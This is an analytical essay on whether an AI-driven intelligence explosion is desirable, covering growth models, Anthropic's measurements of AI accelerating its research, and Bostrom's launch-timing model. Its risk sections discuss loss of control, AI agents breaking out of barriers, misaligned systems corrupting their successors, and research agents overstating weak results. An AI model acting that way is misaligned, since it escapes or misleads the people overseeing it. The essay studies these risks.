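# Is an AI-driven intelligence explosion desirable? Faster progress against loss of control and concentration of power

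## What an intelligence explosion is and what would make one desirable

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. It would happen if AI systems took over AI research and built successors that were better at research, which then built better successors still. This process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when it needs no human work. Its expected end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. People face a practical choice about whether to bring about, slow or forbid an intelligence explosion, because frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) now aim to automate their own research.

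The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition relies on the machine to explain how to control it, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any independent way of checking it.

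Good wanted the machine built early, and he opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on it. He cited an economist's estimate that J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much (a "megakeynes"), but added that "the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

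That aside separates two questions that people still confuse: the factual question of whether AI research will feed on itself fast enough to explode, and the normative question of whether anyone should want it to. Good treated the first as nearly settled and left the second open. He was too confident about dates. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed that it would all happen in 1978.

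### How the software loop works

Most current work concerns the software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code, without more or better chips. The fullest recent treatment is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. It concentrates on software because software has the fastest feedback. A better chip needs years of manufacturing and construction before it can help design the next one, whereas a company can use a better model for research almost at once.

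The loop starts with the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over the work people now do to build new ones, such as writing code, running experiments, and deciding what to try next. These systems run on chips, so the effective research workforce depends on how much computing power ("compute") a company has and how efficiently its models use it. This workforce then finds software improvements. Some let the same chips run more copies of a model, and others let the same training budget produce a more capable model. Both increase the effective workforce, which then finds the next improvements sooner.

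The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate roughly 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). Models produce about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a human researcher one working day, so this capacity is equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty in each direction. This assumes that an expert-level system takes no more compute to run than today's models, and that the company uses all of its capacity for research rather than serving customers. Even a tenth of the estimate would be two million researchers, while frontier developers now employ thousands.

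Technologies have helped to improve themselves before, as when better chips ran better chip-design software. But people still did most of the work, which limited how fast the technology could improve. As AI systems do more of AI research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of it. At full automation, even the present pace of efficiency gains would expand the AI research workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. AI companies have already automated a good deal of their research, as Anthropic's 2026 measurements show, but Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the level that would start an intelligence explosion.

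### Diminishing returns and the growth formula

Four frictions work against the loop: diminishing returns, limited compute, tasks that resist automation, and processes that simply take time. Only the first has a developed mathematics. Researchers pick the easy discoveries first, so each further advance costs more effort than the last. Economists write this as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

where A is the quality of software, E is the amount of effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour adds, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation the workforce grows in proportion to software quality, so E is a constant times A. Put that in, and the growth rate of software, g, equals a constant times A^(λ−β). Differentiating gives

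dg/dt = k · g², with k = λ − β

and the solution is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − t/t*), with t* = 1/(k · g₀).

Whether progress accelerates depends on the sign of k. The literature usually expresses this with the ratio r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort". If r is above 1, k is positive and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the pace stays constant, and if it is below 1, the acceleration fades. With r above 1, the pace is double its starting value at half of t*, ten times its starting value at 0.9 t*, and infinite at t*, though nobody expects that to happen in practice.

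The numbers come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. It compares the growth of research effort, using the number of published papers as a proxy, with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so k is 0.39 and each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the current rate for training efficiency, t* is about 19 months and progress reaches the tenfold pace at about 17 months. This is the basis for Chan and colleagues' headline result that within about a year and a half of full automation, progress would be ten times faster, so that a year's worth of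 today's progress would take five weeks.

This result deserves less weight than its precision suggests. The 90% credible intervals for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last, for language models, lies wholly above 1. The timing is also very sensitive to k. If λ exceeded β by only 0.1, reaching the tenfold pace would take five years and require software to become about ten billion times better, compared with roughly 370 times at the central estimate. Nobody knows whether software can improve that much.

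The value of λ is suspicious too. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would much more than double their output, whereas in the standard model λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. Keeping r the same and capping λ at 1 moves the tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23. A likely cause, which Chan and colleagues raise, is that companies' compute grew rapidly alongside their staff over the years in the data, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. The true r would then be lower. Other flaws have the opposite effect. Counting only papers on language models leaves out ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, whose research effort has probably grown more slowly, and most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training.

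### Compute, stubborn tasks and slow processes

Researchers need chips to test new ideas. In the simplest formula that gives both labour and compute a role, Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds. If the stock of chips stays fixed while AI labour multiplies, only the remaining third of r counts, and all of their estimates fall below 1. This correction would cancel the year and a half, which is also based on their figures.

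The size of the correction depends on how easily clever researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but two versions of their model gave opposite answers. An explosion looks impossible if useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, and it is unclear whether they do. Even with a real compute bottleneck, progress may still speed up a lot. One formula discussed in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* caps the speed-up at about thirty times, however many superintelligent researchers a company adds. That cap would rule out runaway acceleration but could still allow two and a half years of progress in a month.

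Training data poses a similar problem, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. Models can generate their own practice material where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics, coding and much of AI research. Biology mostly relies on slow, noisy experiments for feedback. An intelligence explosion might therefore push some abilities far ahead of others.

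There is hardly any evidence about tasks that are difficult to automate, and no one has data on which tasks these will be or how long they will remain so. If a twentieth of the work still takes people as long as it does now, and everything else has to wait for it, the whole process can run at most twenty times faster, however fast the rest becomes. Chan and colleagues point to a theoretical model by Tom Davidson and co-authors in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it advances fast enough in both software and hardware. The model shows that this is possible in principle.

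The last friction is waiting time. A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers cannot make it finish at once. Real improvement therefore comes in rounds, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time. The formula for g instead treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain went back into research immediately. If the generation time has any lower limit above zero, only finitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite at some t*. That would require the rounds to shrink towards zero, and quickly. In an old toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it very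 unlikely that the time needed for actual training and testing could shrink like this.

Ord instead expects growth to pass through four phases. It starts at the rate that human researchers can sustain, speeds up as automation shortens the rounds, settles at a much faster but steady rate once the rounds can get no shorter, and flattens as the software approaches some ceiling. The hyperbolic formula might describe the second phase well and fail afterwards. This offers little comfort, because even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no explosion in the mathematical sense, would pack a decade of progress into each year.

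Ord also finds that no finite set of measurements can establish whether growth will run away, because that depends on the whole future relation between capability and improvement, which can't be inferred without strong assumptions about its form. For example, monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the start of a hyperbola but may not be one. A measured r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but a government that waits for proof will not get it in time.

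### What there is to gain and to lose

If the loop does run, the benefits that Chan and colleagues list are medical cures and new technologies, such as atom-by-atom manufacturing, arriving years or decades early. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can stand in for human researchers to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The possible results they list include much longer healthy lives, material abundance for everyone, and better tools for cooperation and government. Steady progress would presumably deliver much of this too, but later. The case for an explosion, as opposed to AI progress in general, therefore depends on how much it is worth to have these benefits sooner and how much risk the extra speed adds.

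The most certain drawback is that people and institutions do not speed up along with the technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times the speed. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Chan and colleagues add that threats and defences may accelerate unequally. In computer security, both can spread as quickly as software. In biology, AI could help design a virus as readily as a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and inject it into one person at a time.

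A graver danger is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. This could happen if AI systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims or use means that their developers and users did not intend. Automating research makes misalignment harder to catch, because people who no longer do the work lose chances to notice faults and the skill to recognise them. A misaligned system that builds its successors can also corrupt them. Chan and colleagues take the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026 as an early sign of how AI systems might get past the barriers around them, and they consider the marginalisation or extinction of humanity the most extreme possible outcome. Ord adds that bigger jumps between one model and the next deprive society of the chance to learn from the harms that moderately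 powerful systems do.

Another danger is concentration of power, in which a person, company or state gains so large an advantage that others can no longer check it. Courts, legislatures and rivals can restrain the powerful only as long as nobody can plan and act far better than everyone else. During an explosion, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and rivals who see this coming have a reason to strike first. Over a longer period, a government that has automated its own offices needs the cooperation of fewer people. This danger does not depend on misalignment, because an AI system that faithfully obeys its owner would also help that owner seize power.

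Chan and colleagues acknowledge several reasons for less concern. AI systems may become superhuman in narrow fields long before they do so generally, which would give society time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation would slow the effects on the physical world. AI could also speed up safety research, and if new capabilities spread quickly to competitors, the checks on power may hold. The paper quantifies neither these considerations nor the dangers. It makes a good case for taking the risks seriously but does not try to show that they outweigh the benefits.

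### Can later AI solve the problems?

One response to these problems is that only alignment matters. If superintelligence is misaligned, the other problems will never come up, and if it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree, since it is a poor use of effort to search for drugs that an AI system will soon find in an afternoon. But they argue that several important decisions can't be put off until AI can help.

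Some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a country or a company, probably before any AI system could seize power for itself, because the people involved would already have money and positions of power. They would then control the later superintelligence and would be unlikely to use it to restore the balance of power. Other problems arrive late, but the chance to deal with them comes early. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and the last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a side that already has superintelligence has no reason to sign. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future resources to a one-in-five chance of all of them.

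The argument about seizing power is the most convincing, since it depends only on the order of events. The argument about slow treaties is shakier, because it relies on the assumption that superintelligent advisers would not speed up human bargaining much. Both bear on whether an explosion is desirable, even though MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are not arguing that fast progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace. If some safeguards have to exist beforehand, whether an explosion is a good bet could depend on whether the world already has them.

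### Compared with what, for whom, and who decides

Whether an intelligence explosion is desirable depends on the alternative. Steady progress would bring many of the same dangers, including misaligned superintelligence, but with more time to prepare for each. A slower explosion would require pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. The proposed speed limit on AI that improves AI is an example. A halt would avoid the new dangers for as long as it lasted, but it would also delay the cures. Under either pacing or a halt, a company or country that holds back may lose to one that does not, so an agreement between rivals needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply.

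MacAskill and Moorhouse list starting an intelligence explosion earlier as one way to soften it. Algorithmic progress made now uses up improvements that would otherwise come in a rush later, so the peak rate of progress might be lower and the period with useful AI advice longer. Someone who fears a fast explosion could therefore favour faster progress today, though this reasoning fails if the early progress itself starts the feedback loop.

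Whether an intelligence explosion is desirable also depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, a choice should be judged by its effects on people who already exist. Many of them will die of diseases that faster progress might cure, which counts heavily against each year of delay. An impersonal view also counts the lives of all possible future people. Extinction would then be so great a loss that even a small reduction in its probability can justify a long wait. Nick Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence and Charles Jones's model of faster growth against the risk of extinction both show how much the answer depends on which view one takes.

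At present the decision lies largely with a few frontier developers, who use their most capable systems internally before anyone outside sees them. In 1962, Good thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He hoped that an American and a Russian machine would meet at a summit and decide to merge. He did not worry about concentration of power in that essay, but Chan and colleagues do, even when a regulator holds the power. They warn that a government able to slow AI research could do so at every company except its favourite.

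## Anthropic's 2026 measurements of AI speeding up AI research

How soon people will have to decide about an intelligence explosion depends on how much of AI research the companies have already automated, and most of the evidence is inside those companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released some of its evidence in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. They divide building a model into engineering (writing code, setting up machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). They conclude that Claude can solve loosely specified engineering problems and can carry out a well-specified experiment at least as well as a skilled person, but is still much worse at choosing goals.

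Public benchmarks already showed fast progress. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures how long a software task can be, in human working time, for a model to still have a 50% chance of completing it. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of twelve hours a year after that. The internal data matter because a model can do well on long, clearly defined tasks without speeding up the work of the company that uses it by much.

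### Code, speed tests and judgement

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent, Claude Code. The figure is probably a slight underestimate, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code and some of the rest was produced by automatic tools rather than people.

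In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Another problem is that when code is easier to produce, engineers take on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but no one would have spent four years on them, so they did not bring forward four years of planned work.

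In a March poll, 130 people on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The estimates covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and earlier research by METR found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

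The training-speed test measures performance directly instead of relying on people's impressions. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so a real training run is unlikely to go 52 times faster. Comparing the models with each other and with a person is more informative. In under a year, Claude went from roughly human level to far above it on a task where someone else had set the goal and the scoring.

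Judgement is harder to measure. For the next-step test, Anthropic reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had started on a detour, showed various Claude models only what had happened up to then, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

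These are moments when the person had gone wrong, so the test favours the model. Anthropic repeated it on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If all research decisions were of these two kinds, Mythos Preview would beat its human colleagues overall only when more than two thirds of their decisions were detours. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still progress on a skill that matters, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than the people it works with.

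Chan and colleagues report that, according to figures Anthropic published in September, the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This share measures what is required for the software loop more directly than any count of code does, though people still had to be more closely involved in about three quarters of the work.

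Other companies describe similar changes in less detail. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol at every stage of development, and that their token output per person more than doubled with it. Tokens measure how much the researchers use the model, which may not match how much it helps them. OpenAI also announced that Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) places both models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

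### Amdahl's law

Eight times as much code does not make research eight times as fast, because writing code is only part of research. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up as

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original working time that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, half of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, those 50 days shrink to about 6, and the whole project takes 56 days, a speed-up of 1.8. Even if the code appeared instantly, the project would still take 50 days. If AI could instead speed up 90 of the 100 days, the same eightfold gain would cut the project to about 21 days, a speed-up of 4.7. Once AI is reasonably fast, reducing the share of the work that still depends on people helps much more than making AI even faster.

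The same formula applies to the September figure of 26%. If AI did that share of the work instantly and did not speed up the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup has to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

Anthropic has already run into this limit. Engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and staff have many more ideas than the company can pursue. An automated reviewer helps, but Anthropic found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai.

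Favaro and Clark argue that this need not hold progress back for long. They say most advances in AI are incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at that. They add that even if Claude never learns to choose research problems well, the evidence implies "compounding acceleration", because people would spend their time on the few percent of the work that sets the direction. Amdahl's law supports only part of this, because the speed-up has a ceiling as long as people have to do a fixed share of the work at their present speed. The speed-up stops compounding as it nears that ceiling, and can continue only if AI takes over some of that share or makes people faster at it.

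### METR's assessment

All the internal figures so far come from the companies themselves. METR began an outside investigation of Anthropic in August 2026 and published the results on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The investigators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and headcount, and Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was speeding it up. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

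METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence is mainly Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is less certain than that interval, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

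Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement), notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. The newer internal models make that reading hard to defend.

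Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A single good idea can therefore speed up progress for a while. However, the first reasoning models came out in 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they can't easily explain a further doubling. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it either. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the present acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

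Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

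A doubling of progress would mean that individual researchers have become much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

Model capability grows through training compute and better algorithms. If compute is still growing at the same rate, any acceleration has to come from algorithms. To double the overall pace, algorithmic progress would need to run 2.5 times as fast if compute had contributed half as much as algorithms to the old pace, and three times as fast if the two had contributed equally. Cotra allows a range of two to three. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments stays the same, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers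 would have to work four to nine times as fast. They would also use up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up from internal models at about twelve times.

That agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If compute has a weight of about two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill assign it, researchers would have to work eight to 27 times as fast to achieve the same step, even before the easy discoveries run out. Either Anthropic's staff have sped up more than they think, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses, or a shortage of chips holds research back less than that formula implies. The last possibility would make an intelligence explosion more likely.

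### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contain a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and that the automation of research be a plausible cause.

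Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had less than doubled its pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the company might plausibly have passed that level. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

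In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

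The policy counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one, which has the advantage of giving an early warning. The difference still matters to anyone who uses the announcement as evidence, because Anthropic forecast a doubling and did not concede that it had measured one. The forecast may be consistent with METR's estimate. METR compared the past year with an average over nineteen months, whereas the policy compares it with the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped much, which may have been faster than that average.

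### What AI researchers cannot yet do alone

METR measured what people and AI achieve together. In another 2026 study, AI agents worked without human help and got much worse results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that most tests of agents in AI research give them a fixed score to improve. Agents have beaten human experts on several of these tasks, including optimising small language models. But a researcher also has to choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle a question, and notice when an approach has failed. A few projects have therefore submitted AI-written papers to anonymous conference reviewers, whose verdicts depend partly on luck. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report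 only those that are accepted.

Kirgis and colleagues instead gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for Claude Opus 4.8, further credit for running experiments, and open access to the web. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they could judge the work in depth.

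The agents did all the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed were close to those the human authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small datasets, some artificial, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They had AI reviewers criticise their drafts over dozens of rounds. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They left more than half of their credit unspent. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

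This evidence is slightly weaker because the graders knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and because there were only two papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a poor choice of set-up probably did not cause them. Stronger models have come out since.

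These results suggest that AI does well when it has a fixed score to improve and badly when it has to judge its own progress. Claude's 52-fold result fits this, as does a safety-research experiment in which Claude agents far outdid two people on a problem for which people had chosen the question and supplied a scoring rubric. The agents that worked on the two unpublished papers had no such score. They proposed reasonable directions but could not tell when their evidence was too weak or when to start again. Anthropic's staff still mostly make these judgements themselves, which is probably how the company can work twice as fast while AI agents fail on their own.

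### Three futures

Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, the exponential trends level off, perhaps because no amount of extra data and compute produces the judgement of a great researcher, or because chips and electricity run short. Existing models would still spread through the economy and let a company of 100 people do the work of 1,000. This future would give societies the most time to adapt, but Favaro and Clark think it unlikely, because every ability that Anthropic can measure has so far stayed on its exponential trend.

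In the second scenario, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set the direction and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A government could use the same gain in capacity to watch its whole population or manipulate people individually. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this second scenario.

The third future is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors and the pace depends on computing power. People would mainly oversee and check the work. Favaro and Clark are least sure what would happen to alignment here. The models might find solutions that people have not, or might be wise enough to stop. Alternatively, today's rare cases of misalignment could multiply as models build other models, until people lose control. Even in this future, the benefits would reach people more slowly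 than the models improved, because some facts, such as a drug's effects over decades of use, take time to observe.

Anthropic's dismissal of the first future is the weakest part of its argument. An S-curve looks exponential until it bends, so the absence of a bend so far is only modest evidence against a stall. Kirgis and colleagues also found the poor judgement that Anthropic names as a possible cause of one. The second future is easier to believe because much of it has already happened at Anthropic. The company does not argue for hurrying towards the third. It writes that more time to deal with the consequences would probably be good if an effective slowdown were possible, and it has offered to pause if its rivals verifiably do the same.

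AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic, probably by a factor of about two, but nobody has shown that this acceleration can sustain itself. To show that, the pace would have to keep rising even if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff. METR compared one year with an earlier period, and a single ratio can't distinguish a one-time increase from the start of continuing acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. One extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which Mowshowitz quotes, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete research projects of several months by mid-2028. If either forecast is roughly right, governments have between one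 and two years to decide what they want.

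## Nick Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence

If governments have only a year or two to decide how fast AI should advance, they need some idea of how much harm a delay would do. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning that superintelligence could end humanity, makes the fullest formal case for moving fast. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that building it is more like a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease than like Russian roulette. Someone can stay alive by declining to play Russian roulette, whereas the disease will kill the patient without the operation. The operation might also kill the patient, but each day of waiting adds a small risk of death.

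About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine changes radically. Superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Whether and when to launch it depends on how dangerous it is, how quickly safety is improving, and how good life would be afterwards. Bostrom builds a series of models from these factors.

All of them count only the interests of people who already exist, which is known as the person-affecting view. Bostrom took the impersonal view in his best-known earlier work, such as "Astronomical Waste", but here he leaves future generations for a later paper, which he says he may never write. He also sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds or the possibility that the world is a simulation.

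### Launch now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people have 40 years left to live on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that constant risk, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

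Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) · 1400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%.

The general version uses m0 for the yearly risk of death before the launch, m1 for the risk after a successful one, and q0 and q1 for the quality of life before and after. Quality-adjusted life expectancy is q0/m0 without superintelligence and (1 − x) · q1/m1 with it, so launching is better if

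x < 1 − (q0 · m1)/(q1 · m0).

The threshold is so high because people could live another 1,400 years, 35 times the 40 years they would risk. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would be 33%. It would rise to 67% if life also became twice as good. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections.

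Bostrom also assumes that everyone gets the 1,400 years. If only a tenth of the population received the treatments, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would still be 77%, but the other nine tenths would bear the risk without gaining any extra years. Bostrom mentions that some countries and individuals might gain far more than others, but he doesn't analyze this in the paper. His results therefore can't settle whether people should want an explosion that might also concentrate power.

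### How long to wait for a safer launch

People could also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls at a steady proportional rate s, so that at time t it is P = p0 · e^(−s·t). If the launch happens at time t, average remaining life is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − P)/m1.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of still being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the length of life afterwards.

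The best date is the one at which a little more waiting does exactly as much harm as good. Waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe by s·P a year, which is worth s·P/m1 years of life, and each year of waiting is also a year of ordinary life. The cost is the chance m0 of dying before the launch and missing a prize worth (1 − P)/m1. The two sides balance when

s·P/m1 + 1 = m0 · (1 − P)/m1,

and solving for P gives

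P = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + s).

People should wait as long as the risk is above this level and launch when it gets there. Bostrom's appendix reaches the same rule by setting the derivative of E(t) to zero, and states it as a date:

t* = (1/s) · ln[p0 · (m0 + s)/(m0 − m1)].

With m0 = 1/40, m1 = 1/1400 and s = 0.1, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%. A starting risk of 50% falls to that level after about 9.5 years. In the model, a fifth of the people alive today die during the wait, and the rest face a 19% chance of dying at the launch. Average life expectancy is still about 900 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

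The published figure for this case is 9.4 years, because a cut of 10% a year corresponds to an s of slightly more than 0.1. Here are some of the other waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | none | none | none | 58 years |
| 1% | none | none | none | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
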